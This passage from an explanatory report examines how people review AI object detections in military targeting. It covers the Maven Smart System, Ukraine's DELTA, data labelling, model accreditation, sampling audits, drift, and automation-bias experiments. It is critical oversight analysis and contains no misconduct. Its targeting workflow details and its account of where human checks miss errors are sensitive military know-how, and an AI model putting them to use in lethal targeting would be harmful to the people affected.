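The analyst can measure the object to help decide whether it is a launcher. A 12-metre vehicle should be about 40 pixels long if each pixel shows 30 centimetres of ground. The analyst can then compare the image with a radar image, in which metal usually stands out, and with older pictures of the same farm. If the same shape was beside the barn last spring, it is more likely to be a grain trailer.

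The launcher may have moved since the satellite took the picture, which may have been well before the box appeared on the map. If the picture is 30 minutes old and the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be up to 20 kilometres away, somewhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. Examining the old picture more closely won't show whether it has moved, so the analyst needs a newer image, live video or a radar track of a vehicle leaving the farm.

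The launcher's significance is the hardest thing to establish from pixels. It could be a decoy, a wreck or a friendly launcher, and a family could be living in the barn. The analyst looks for no-strike outlines on the map, reads earlier reports and asks colleagues who know the area. The launcher's significance also depends on what the staff wants to know. Chabrier-Montijo notes that detections can confirm or refute suspected enemy activity and help the staff decide which areas to watch. A launcher may therefore be useful evidence that a missile unit has moved, even if nobody intends to attack it.

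The corps checks each detection of a possible target against three documents that the commander has approved in advance. The high-payoff target list identifies the kinds of target that matter most. The target selection standards specify how accurate and recent the information must be, and the attack guidance matrix specifies how and when to attack each kind of target. A launcher may be high on the list and still fail the standards because the picture is too old.

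### Accepting, correcting, rejecting or looking again

The analyst can now accept the detection, correct it, reject it or ask for another look. If the analyst accepts it, the software's label goes to other people as one that a person has judged correct, so they have less reason to open the image themselves.

Correcting a detection means changing its label or moving its box. The Field Artillery Association article mentions only accepting and rejecting. If those were the only choices, an analyst who found a fuel truck labelled as a launcher would have to pass on the wrong label or discard the detection of a real vehicle. A correction avoids both and gives the developers a more useful example than a rejection does.

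Rejecting detections removes false alarms, which make up most of the list when the software searches mostly empty land. But a person who wrongly rejects a detection misses a real object that the software had found. Wrong rejections are also harder to discover than wrong acceptances, because later reviewers look at the accepted detections and seldom at the rejected ones.

Another look takes time, and the launcher may leave while the analyst waits, so it makes most sense when a new image could change the decision. CSIS lists "user tasking" among the functions of the MSS interface, but does not say whether this lets an analyst send a sensor back to the farm or only assign the question to a colleague.

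The word "validation" can cause confusion here. In American targeting doctrine, "vetting" means checking the intelligence, and "target validation" means determining whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. An analyst who validates a detection has confirmed that there is a launcher beside the barn, but not that it is a lawful target.

### Handing the detection over

In the 18th Airborne Corps, a detection that passes the check goes to Target Workbench, the part of the MSS where staff rank possible targets. From there it goes to the Army's artillery software or onto a data link that aircraft and other units can read. During an exercise in January 2023, the corps sent targets from North Carolina to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. It also sent targets through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped live bombs. The corps showed that it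 could complete the separate review for sensitive targets within two hours.

The people who receive a target work mainly from a location and a short description. If the analyst was only fairly sure of the label and did not write that down, the recipients will not know about the doubt.

The MSS makes this step very quick. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, according to CSIS, a user selects a detection, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes Stanley narrating one such demonstration as "left click, right click, left click". These clicks move the detection forward without checking it. When staff had to carry detections between eight or nine systems, they wasted time and could mistype a coordinate, but each transfer also gave someone a reason to look again.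 A unit that removes those transfers has to decide where in the process staff should take that second look.

After a strike, the analysts examine the damage in a new image and ask much the same questions as before, including whether the thing that burned was a launcher.

### A duty officer in DELTA

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report, describes this work in a Ukrainian underground command post on the eastern front. The reporters watched screens of live drone video with coloured frames around the objects. Green marked Russian equipment, blue marked Ukrainian forces, and orange marked objects that were hard to identify as friend or foe. Then a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees.

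A duty officer typed the soldier's coordinates into a computer, which put a diamond on the digital map for all units nearby. Within minutes three attack drones were on their way. The first one missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

In the 18th Airborne Corps, the software's detections go straight onto the shared map and people check them afterwards. In this command post, by contrast, the soldier appeared on the shared map only after the officer had entered the coordinates. Other units therefore saw a marker that a person had chosen to place, though they could not tell from the diamond how carefully that person had looked.

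Live video also makes part of the check easier. The officer could see that the soldier was still there, whereas someone checking a still picture of a vehicle may have to work out how far it has driven since. But the colours mark which side an object belongs to, which is harder to determine than what the object is. A Ukrainian and a Russian soldier can look nearly identical from above. Méheut and Konovalova don't describe a separate check that the soldier was Russian between the red frame and the typed coordinates. The officer may have known that no Ukrainians were in that spot. One officer in the room wore three headsets to keep in touch with units on the ground, and knowing where those units are can establish which side a soldier is on faster than any image.

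A yellow box on the MSS map shows that the software has found a possible target. An orange frame in DELTA also shows that the software cannot tell whose it is. The orange frame is a sensible design because it directs the officer's attention to the cases where a person can help most.

DELTA also keeps a history of each target. When an officer clicked on a diamond marking a Russian howitzer, a panel showed when troops had first seen it, how often they had attacked it and which units had done so. This is meant to stop the next unit from attacking a gun that no longer works. A detector that looks at a single frame may correctly label a wrecked howitzer as a howitzer, so the officer needs the history to know that it is out of action.

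A Ukrainian battalion chief of staff said the time from reporting an enemy position to firing the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. That time covers the whole process, so it does not show how long anyone spends checking the detection.

### How much of the output people review

A unit that cannot check everything has to choose which detections go out unchecked. The table below compares four degrees of supervision, using the earlier example of a million tiles containing 1,000 vehicles. The software finds 700 of the vehicles and also produces 4,995 false detections. Each check takes ten seconds, and the reviewer never makes a mistake, which is an optimistic assumption.

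| What people review | Checks | Reviewer time | Time saved | False detections let through | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every detection | 5,695 | 16 hours | none | 0 | 300 |
| Only flagged detections | 4,695 | 13 hours | 3 hours | 500 | 300 |
| A random 10 percent | 570 | 1.6 hours | 14 hours | about 4,500 | 300 |
| None before release | 0 | 0 | 16 hours | 4,995 | 300 |

Reviewing every detection is the safest choice. CSIS describes this arrangement in the MSS, where it says analysts remain responsible for validating the labels.

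In the row for flagged detections, the software releases its 1,000 highest-scoring detections and flags the rest for a person to check. This saves only three hours and lets through 500 false detections, because half of the 1,000 are wrong in this example. The method would work much better with well-calibrated scores, and worse with an overconfident model like the Air Force's experimental one.

The unit could also reverse the rule by having people review only the 1,000 highest-scoring detections and discarding the rest without review. The review takes less than three hours and lets no false detections through, but the number of missed vehicles rises from 300 to 500. A promise that "a person reviews all flagged detections" therefore means little unless people also know what happens to the unflagged ones.

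Checking a random one in ten detections measures the software's precision across the whole batch, but it doesn't show whether any particular unchecked detection is correct. With 570 checks, the unit would learn that precision was about 12 percent, give or take three points, and could withhold the batch. Sampling is unsuitable for a list of things to attack, but it works for a weekly count of trucks on a road, where a known error rate is enough to correct the total.

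Releasing detections with no review is the fastest option, and NGA already does so with some of its products. It is easiest to defend when errors do little harm or when the recipient will check the detection before acting. For example, staff in the 18th Airborne Corps see unreviewed boxes in the live layer, and each box is checked before it becomes a target. A reader elsewhere may mistake the layer for a finished product, and this becomes more likely as the number of users grows.

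The same operation can have full human review at one step and none at another. Manson told Hendrix that the teams building the MSS counted six points in their decision cycle where a person was involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person's role was becoming supervisory. People still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of work may have changed since.

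### Why missed objects stay out of sight

The last column of the table is the same in every row because people start from the software's list of detections. The 300 missed vehicles are not on that list, so reviewing it more carefully does not find them.

A reviewer checks whether a particular box drawn by the software is right, which is a narrower and usually much quicker task than watching raw video to see what is there. The reviewer also tends to know less about the place. An analyst who had watched one compound for a whole shift could notice that the children had stopped playing outside. A reviewer who moves from a box in one valley to a box in the next doesn't know what is normal in either place, and the software doesn't flag the absence of children.

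Manson told Bateman that teams of five people stared at a single raw video feed all day and still missed a lot. Software may well miss less, but checking its detections gives a reviewer almost no idea of how many objects it missed. An hour of checking does give a fair idea of how common false alarms are, because every one appears on the reviewer's screen.

This can make a failing model look better than it is. Reviewers will quickly complain if fog makes the software mark rocks as trucks, but if fog makes it miss trucks, they just have fewer detections to check. According to Probasco, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm had become worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. She does not specify whether they saw more false alarms or fewer real vehicles. They could have noticed either in an exercise, because the staff knows where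 the practice vehicles are, but staff would not have that information about an enemy's vehicles.

The reviewers' feedback also leaves out objects that the software missed. Chabrier-Montijo writes that accepting and rejecting detections helps show where the model falls short, but this only exposes false alarms. Reviewers can't accept or reject a vehicle that the software never marked, so developers who rely on this feedback alone could make the model mark fewer objects without making it better at finding them.

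People can look for misses by opening tiles that the software left unmarked, but this takes a lot of work. In the example, 300 missed vehicles are spread over 994,305 unmarked tiles, or about one in 3,300. A reviewer who opened 10,000 of these tiles at random would need 28 hours and would find about three vehicles. That is too few for a good estimate, because finding three would be consistent with anything from about 60 to 870 missed vehicles in the whole area.

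Starting from another sensor takes less effort. If someone intercepts a military radio signal from a field where the map shows nothing, the analyst has a reason to open that tile. An officer described one case to Méheut and Konovalova in which DELTA combined scattered sightings, most of them meaningless alone, and revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. This works only when another sensor or observer detects the hidden unit. A crew that keeps its radio off and its vehicle under netting may leave no trace on the map.

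## How the models are tested, approved and corrected

Reviewers can't check every output of software that makes millions of detections a day, so people also supervise the underlying model. They label its training data, test it on images that weren't in that data, approve it for a stated use, watch its error rate in service and retrain it when errors increase. A mistake in training or testing can affect every later detection, while a reviewer's mistake about one detection affects only that one.

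Model errors matter more as more people use the models. NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), said in *Hearing on National Security Space Programs* that NGA Maven, the part of the project that finds objects in imagery and video, had more than 30,000 active users by March 2026. Automated tools such as change detection did about 30 percent of basic analytic work at that time.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a hospital example to distinguish these kinds of supervision. A radiologist who corrects an AI report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A designer who watches for drift over many patients and eventually retrains the system provides systemic oversight, and a compliance officer can order the retraining. An analyst using Maven is in the radiologist's position. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people carry the responsibility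 but lack the means to prevent harm. An analyst who can reject false boxes but cannot get the model changed is close to that situation.

### Who labels the training data

A label is usually a box around an object, marked with the object's type. NGA buys labels from contractors, and in September 2024 it invited bids for Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years (NGA, 2024). A year later it awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence, a company founded in 2020 whose partners on the contract include BAE Systems, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The labellers teach models to tell objects apart and pick out targets, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (2025).

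Sequoia's ceiling averages about $101 million a year over seven years, and NGA need not spend all of it. Defense One (2024) therefore exaggerated its size by comparing it with the estimated $800 million that the world had spent on labelling two years earlier.

Enabled Intelligence had 150 employees in Virginia in October 2026, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that another firm, Seekr, will build AI agents to speed up the company's labelling and quality checks while keeping to a 95 percent accuracy standard. At 95 percent, a million labels include 50,000 wrong ones. Scattered mistakes do limited harm, because the model learns what most of its examples have in common. Consistent mistakes are worse, because if every tank transporter is labelled a missile launcher, the model will learn to label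 them that way too. An agent's mistakes are probably more consistent than those of a group of people with different habits, and a second agent trained on the same data may miss them.

Analysts also produce labels in their ordinary work. They record the type, place and time of what they see in a fixed format, and NGA wants to convert more of these records into labels. But analysts record only what their task requires. If an analyst notes three tanks and ignores the ten trucks beside them, a model trained on the converted image will learn to treat trucks as background.

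Ukraine's main collection of annotated battlefield frames is Avengers Labs, a platform that holds five million. Most come from DELTA, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry's announcement does not identify the annotators. Soldiers already mark millions of objects on DELTA's map, but a marker gives only an object's location and type, so someone still has to find the object in the frame. At one minute per frame, annotating the whole set would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 46 people.

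The number of frames is a poor measure of their variety. At 30 frames a second, five million consecutive frames are only 46 hours of video. If the annotators took one frame every ten seconds, the same number of frames would cover nearly 14,000 hours and a far wider range of places, vehicles and weather.

Many developers now share this collection. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames of drone* reports that companies from Ukraine and its partner countries can license it after checks for ties to Russia. Rozouvan's (2026) *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* reports that Britain gained access under an agreement of 24 August 2026. Sharing gives developers more combat footage than any single company could collect, but it also spreads any consistent labelling mistake to every model trained on the data. Two drones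 from different manufacturers could then make the same error, and fusion software could count their agreement as independent confirmation.

### Testing on images the model has not seen

Developers keep part of the labelled data out of training and use it to test the finished model. A score on the training images means little, because a large network can memorise them. A score on held-out images can also be unreliable if they are too similar to the training images. Consecutive frames of drone video are nearly identical, so a developer who shuffles the frames and holds out a random tenth will test the model on near-copies of its training images. Holding out whole flights, places or months gives a more accurate measure of how the model performs on new data.

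Developers can also tune a model to the test without meaning to, by trying twenty versions and keeping the one that scores best. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a civilian programme in which the US standards institute NIST withholds its test data from developers. NGA can easily do something similar by testing a model on images taken after the company finished it, since those images cannot have been in the training set.

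The test also has to cover the conditions in which the model will be used. Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom holds data from different weather, times of day and sensors. More than 100 companies train and validate models there, mainly for intercepting aerial targets. This variety is most useful when developers report results for each condition separately. Suppose a model finds 95 percent of the vehicles in desert images but 30 percent in snow, and nine-tenths of the test vehicles are in the desert. Its overall recall is 88.5 percent, which would badly mislead a unit operating in snow.

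Wrong labels in the test set distort the score too. If 5 percent are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95 percent, while a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes could score 100. The most experienced labellers should therefore label the test set. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth said experienced staff, some with more than 40 years of service, should act as "coaches and mentors to these models". Labelling test images would be a good way to do this.

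### Approval for a stated use

NGA began piloting the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM) in August 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) described it as an attempt to set a government standard for the robustness and reliability of computer vision models in national security. According to NGA (2024), the accreditors assess how a programme develops and tests its models, which matters because a poor model can score well on a badly designed test.

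NGA also set criteria for a model card, which in general AI practice is a short document that gives a model's purpose, training data, measured performance and known weaknesses. NGA does not appear to have published a completed card. A useful card for a launcher detector might limit the detector's approval to daylight satellite images of desert and farmland, and record that nobody had tested it in snow. An officer planning a winter operation would then know to ask for another test.

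Whitworth announced that NGA had accredited two models by 21 May 2025. NGA Maven used one, and a partner in the intelligence community had developed the other. This appears to be the latest published count, but there is no public total of the models in use, so readers can't tell from it what share of the daily detections comes from accredited models. Whitworth invited other developers to apply and promised to keep the process quick.

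A year later, NGA opened an accreditation campaign for industry, which was to run until 21 July 2026, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). The agency appears to have published no results. Markham said that NGA had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself. Accreditation takes 90 days, and buyers can treat an accredited model as vetted for operational use, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. The prospect of contracts gives companies a reason to submit their models. But "vetted for operational use" omits the conditions on the card, so a buyer who hears only that phrase may assume that a model approved for one task is approved for all tasks.

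NGA also trains people through its GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), which has separate material for developers and users and ran pilot classes in April and May 2024. The course teaches participants to assess the risks of applying AI to GEOINT, and it covers the law of armed conflict and reducing civilian harm. Everyone who takes the certification is asked to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. The pledge makes the duty explicit, but it does not show that the signer can recognise a failing model. A practical exam on images with known errors would be better evidence.

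The agency has since created a post for an AI standards lead, who is to keep development in line with American values and rules of engagement (ExecutiveGov). In May 2026 its new director, Michele Bredenkamp, said that a framework covering AI governance was nearly ready (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT*, 2026). By June, current staff were also getting new training (Novelly, *Want to join NGA?*, 2026).

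### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

NGA sends out some products that no person has touched. It puts a template around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", Whitworth said while he was director. A matrix on the template shows whether software exploited the image, disseminated the product or did both. Software fills in the matrix from each product's details. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release the template or its full wording.

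Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what they were looking at, so that they could judge the risk and ask more questions. The label serves that purpose because a reader who sees it won't mistake the software's output for an analyst's judgment. The matrix also distinguishes reports that software only sent out from those in which it interpreted the image as well.

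However, readers can know that software made a product without knowing how often the software is wrong. The same label could appear on a count of ships in a clear harbour and on a product that picks out vehicles in snow. Most readers lack both the time and the training to check the original image. A staff officer may also leave the label off when copying a number onto a slide. If nearly every product carries the label, readers will probably stop noticing it. A product without the label may seem more reliable than it is, since a person could have checked it for only ten seconds.

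The label would be more useful if it also gave a recent audit result, such as 47 of the last 50 detections of this type being correct, and the name of an analyst to call. Whitworth said a person may still need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

### What a sampling audit can show

In a sampling audit, a person draws detections at random, checks each one against its image and counts the errors. Suppose the auditor checks 300 and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct detections in a row would be:

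0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

A higher error rate would make an error-free sample even less likely, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of error-free checks. The table applies the rule to a million detections, at ten seconds per check.

| Checks with no error | Time needed | Upper limit on error rate | Mistakes possible in a million |
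|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 minutes | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 83 hours | 0.01% | 100 |

Even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, there could therefore still be 10,000 mistakes. A single error in the sample would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 percent.

Random samples provide very little information about rare objects. If 100 of the million detections are labeled "missile launcher", a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including even one of them. An audit would probably miss the errors even if all 100 labels were wrong. Auditors can avoid this by sampling each type separately. Checking all 100 launcher detections takes 17 minutes.

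That remedy fails for launchers that the software mislabelled. If 100 real launchers are among 900,000 detections labelled "truck", the auditor must check about 27,000 of them, which takes 75 hours, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Launchers that the software never marked are not in the sample.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, and in imagery they often aren't. One bank of fog can produce hundreds of false detections in one afternoon. An auditor who takes all 300 detections from three images learns about only three scenes, so a good sample draws on many places, days and sensors.

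### Drift, retraining and wrong corrections

Repeated audits can reveal model drift. Suppose a model is normally wrong in 1 percent of its detections, and a change of season raises this to 3 percent. In a daily sample of 300 detections, the expected number of errors rises from three to nine. If the unit investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once a month at the normal error rate, and it will investigate on about four days in five at the higher rate.

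Precision can drop even when the model hasn't become worse. In the earlier example of a million tiles, precision was 12 percent with 1,000 vehicles present. If half the vehicles drive away, precision falls to 7 percent even though the model's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, so retraining would be the wrong response.

Audits of detections also don't reveal a drop in recall. To detect one, a unit needs to test the model on places where it already knows what is there, such as its own vehicle parks. If the model found 95 of 100 parked trucks in October and finds 60 in December, snow is a likely cause. This test is better at revealing the effects of weather than of enemy camouflage, because the unit isn't trying to hide its own trucks from the model.

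Once people have confirmed the drift, developers retrain the model on new labels. Analysts' corrections are a convenient source of these labels, and NGA says it aims to increase analyst feedback to models. Typically, an accepted detection becomes a positive example, a corrected one gets a new box or type, and a rejected one becomes an example of background.

Wrong corrections enter the data in the same way. Suppose an analyst rejects a real howitzer under netting because it looks like a bush. Retraining on that image teaches the model to treat such shapes as background, so it gives similar howitzers lower scores. Some fall below the confidence threshold, so analysts never see them and can't correct the mistake. If the mislabeled image is also in the test set, the test counts missing the howitzer as a correct result.

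If an analyst instead accepts a grain trailer as a launcher, the retrained model will mark more grain trailers, and other analysts will see them and may object. Developers should therefore have a second person review rejections before using them in training, especially those of high-scoring detections. One mistakenly rejected howitzer among millions of examples will hardly matter, but the same mistake made by a whole shift for a month might.

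Retraining can also make a model worse at what it did well before, as it did with ground-level images in Liezenga and colleagues' test. Developers can catch this by running every new version on the old test sets as well as the new one, and they can keep the previous version ready to restore if needed.

### Models built in the field

Units now retrain some models close to the fighting. The GEOINT AI/ML Light-Edge Resilient System (GAMBLER) is a portable set of AI tools for unclassified video and still images from small drones and other tactical sources. It detects objects in the images and sends the results to soldiers' handheld devices. Whitworth says units can use it to train a model on a new type of object in hours or days instead of months.

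NGA tested a prototype with the 18th Airborne Corps near Fort Bragg in May 2025. Defense Daily's *NGA, Army Unit Test AI-Based System For Locating And Identifying Objects* reports that the system can train models during operations. According to NGA, a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division fed live drone video into GAMBLER at another exercise and used the output to help target moving and stationary objects. A model built in the field can therefore influence decisions about attacks soon after it is built.

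Fast updates matter because, if an enemy starts welding metal cages onto its tanks, a model that takes months to update will miss many of them in the meantime. But if a model is built in two days for immediate use, a 90-day accreditation can't be finished first. The public accounts of GAMBLER don't describe how such models are tested. Since AGAIM assesses how developers build and test models, NGA could in principle accredit the GAMBLER procedure once and require a short local test for each new model.

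A local test can give only a rough estimate of how well a model performs. Suppose soldiers label 200 images of the caged tank and hold out 50 for testing, and the model finds the tank in 45 of those 50. Its measured recall is 90 percent, but with so few images the true figure could plausibly be between 79 and 96 percent. If all 50 images came from two flights, the uncertainty is greater.

False alarms are easier to test because empty footage is plentiful. If the model marks nothing in 3,000 varied empty frames, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1 percent of frames, by the rule of three. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, so up to 108 could still contain a false box. That is tolerable when the boxes only show a person where to look, but much less so when they go straight to other units. A sensible local rule would be to have a person check every detection from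 a new model until the unit has a record of its errors.

NGA has been handing GAMBLER over to each military service, and the services decide how to use it, according to AFCEA's *NGA Deals AI Hand With GAMBLER*. They may therefore end up with different rules.

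## How well people catch the machine's mistakes

The earlier comparison of review policies assumed a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Real reviewers accept some false detections and reject some correct ones. Experiments with radar, sonar and aircraft images indicate roughly how often this happens, though few used working analysts and none used Maven or DELTA.

### Trusting too much, trusting too little and tiring

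Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, such as when an analyst accepts a grain trailer as a missile launcher because the software labelled it that way, and errors of omission, such as when an analyst scrolls past a real launcher because the software drew no box around it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated output that is correct. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

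Frequent false alarms can turn people's overreliance on a machine into aversion to it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on this "cry wolf" effect. In one experiment it describes, operators lost trust in an automatic aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even when it performed perfectly on difficult ones. A detector that labels an obvious rock as a truck may therefore lose a reviewer's trust on the difficult cases where the reviewer needs help.

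Attention also declines during a long watch. In the British prison research, volunteers caught fewer incidents in the second hour than in the first. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching too early. People also tend to stop after finding one target, so a reviewer who confirms a launcher may close the image without noticing a second one.

### Ability and readiness to say yes

A reviewer who starts accepting fewer false detections has not necessarily become better at recognising them. The reviewer may simply be accepting fewer detections of every kind. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations by using two rates:

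Hit rate = correct detections accepted ÷ all correct detections

False acceptance rate = wrong detections accepted ÷ all wrong detections

The measure of ability is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 60 percent becomes 0.25 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell right from wrong at all. The criterion measures readiness to say yes, and a negative value means that the person says yes easily:

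criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

These three invented reviewers show the difference:

| Reviewer | Correct detections accepted | Wrong detections accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Skilled | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The lenient and strict reviewers are equally good at telling real objects from false detections. An order to "be more careful" could make the lenient reviewer as strict as the other, which would stop three-quarters of the false detections that used to get through but also lose a third of the real objects. To get a skilled reviewer, a unit has to make real objects and false detections easier to tell apart, for example with sharper images, more time or better training.

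Automatic marks on an image can shift analysts' criterion for calling an object a target without improving their ability to tell targets from other objects. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, tested 12 expert radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, and the analysts clicked on those they judged to be targets. In some blocks of images, red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated detector had picked out. The researchers set the precision of these marks at 80, 50 or 33 percent and told the analysts the figure. They compared each marked block with a matching unmarked one.

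| Precision of the marks | Targets found without marks | Targets found with marks | Non-targets chosen without marks | Non-targets chosen with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

The analysts said yes more often to both targets and non-targets when the marks were good, and less often to both when the marks were poor. The study found that the marks' precision had no significant effect on the change in d′, a measure of how well the analysts told targets from non-targets. But a test of 12 people could have missed a modest effect, and the d′ values in the study's table aren't fully consistent with its average rates.

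In the bottom row, where only a third of the marks were right, analysts found fewer targets than they did with no marks. This result matters most for searches of mostly empty land, where an even smaller share of detections can be right. In the earlier example of a million tiles, the share was only 12 percent.

### Trained operators and automatic cues

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an older American experiment which also found that marks could fail to help. Twelve observers saw the same 180 radar images twice, once plain and once with four boxes around possible targets. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. The observers had to point to the launcher and say how confident they were.

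The boxes made the observers more confident but not faster or more accurate. When all four boxes were false alarms, the observers did worse than with no boxes.

A 1986 study that See and colleagues cite offers a likely explanation. Operators designated the right target 67 percent of the time without help. An automatic aid with no false alarms raised this to 93 percent, and one with a single false alarm per image raised it to 90 percent. With three false alarms per image, it fell back to 67 percent. The 1997 images had four boxes and one launcher, so at least three boxes were false alarms, enough to erase the aid's benefit in the earlier study.

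The experiment by Smith and colleagues is closer to present-day work. They tested 36 active-duty American military personnel trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Unmanned vehicles had recorded the images, and the researchers added synthetic targets. The software drew a dashed circle around each suspicious object, and the operator clicked to accept or reject it. The researchers matched the software's behaviour to that of systems in service, so its error rates are secret.

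When rested, the trained operators found 79 percent of the most important targets, with or without the software's cues. They accepted about 27 percent of the wrong cues they saw and, in the same session, rejected about 22 percent of the right ones.

Sonar rates won't carry over exactly to satellite images, but they show what a fallible reviewer does to the example of a million tiles. The software had produced 700 correct detections and 4,995 false ones, from an area with 1,000 vehicles. After review:

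- correct detections accepted: 700 × 0.78 = 546
- false detections accepted: 4,995 × 0.27 = 1,349
- precision: 546 ÷ (546 + 1,349) = 29 percent
- recall: 546 ÷ 1,000 = 55 percent

The reviewer raises precision from 12 to 29 percent and removes nearly three-quarters of the false alarms. However, most of the accepted detections are still wrong, and the reviewer also discards 154 real vehicles that the software had found.

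Smith and colleagues also kept the operators awake for about 24 hours, with sessions at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., around midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. The average sleepiness rating rose from 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale. The hit rate stayed close to 79 percent, and the average session with cues shortened from 103 minutes to 73.

The operators became worse at judging when they were right. The researchers scored how well each person's confidence separated hits from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average fell from 0.75 to 0.70. The drop is small, but commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. The operators' trust in the cues also fell.

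This does not prove that the cues protected tired operators. Every late session included them, so nobody knows how tired operators would have done without them, and practice may have hidden some of the decline. The result is also compatible with the prison research, because the sonar operators could scroll at their own pace and go back, while a person watching live video may miss an event during a few seconds of inattention.

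### What nine countries showed about reliance

Radar and sonar experiments have too few participants to show much about who is most likely to overtrust a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied that question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

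The respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They began with five practice rounds, learning after each answer whether it was right. They then did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. After the respondent's first answer, a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, usually gave a recommendation, and the respondent could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They also described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

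Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with experience, which the researchers measured with an index combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent for those at the top. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

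About half of the recommendations were right, so switching was not necessarily an error. The curve therefore shows who relies on advice, and only indirectly who relies on it too much. Its upper end is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1. The study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't prove that a person's reliance will follow the curve as they learn more about AI.

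If the pattern holds for individuals, a short introduction to AI could make complete beginners more trusting before further experience makes them more careful. That would matter for the MSS, which gained tens of thousands of new users in 2026.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

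The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible for a respondent to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers put the figures at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. It looks odd that an adjustment should double both numbers, but the cause is a change of denominator:

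| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switches to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| Switches as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switches as a share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Published adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

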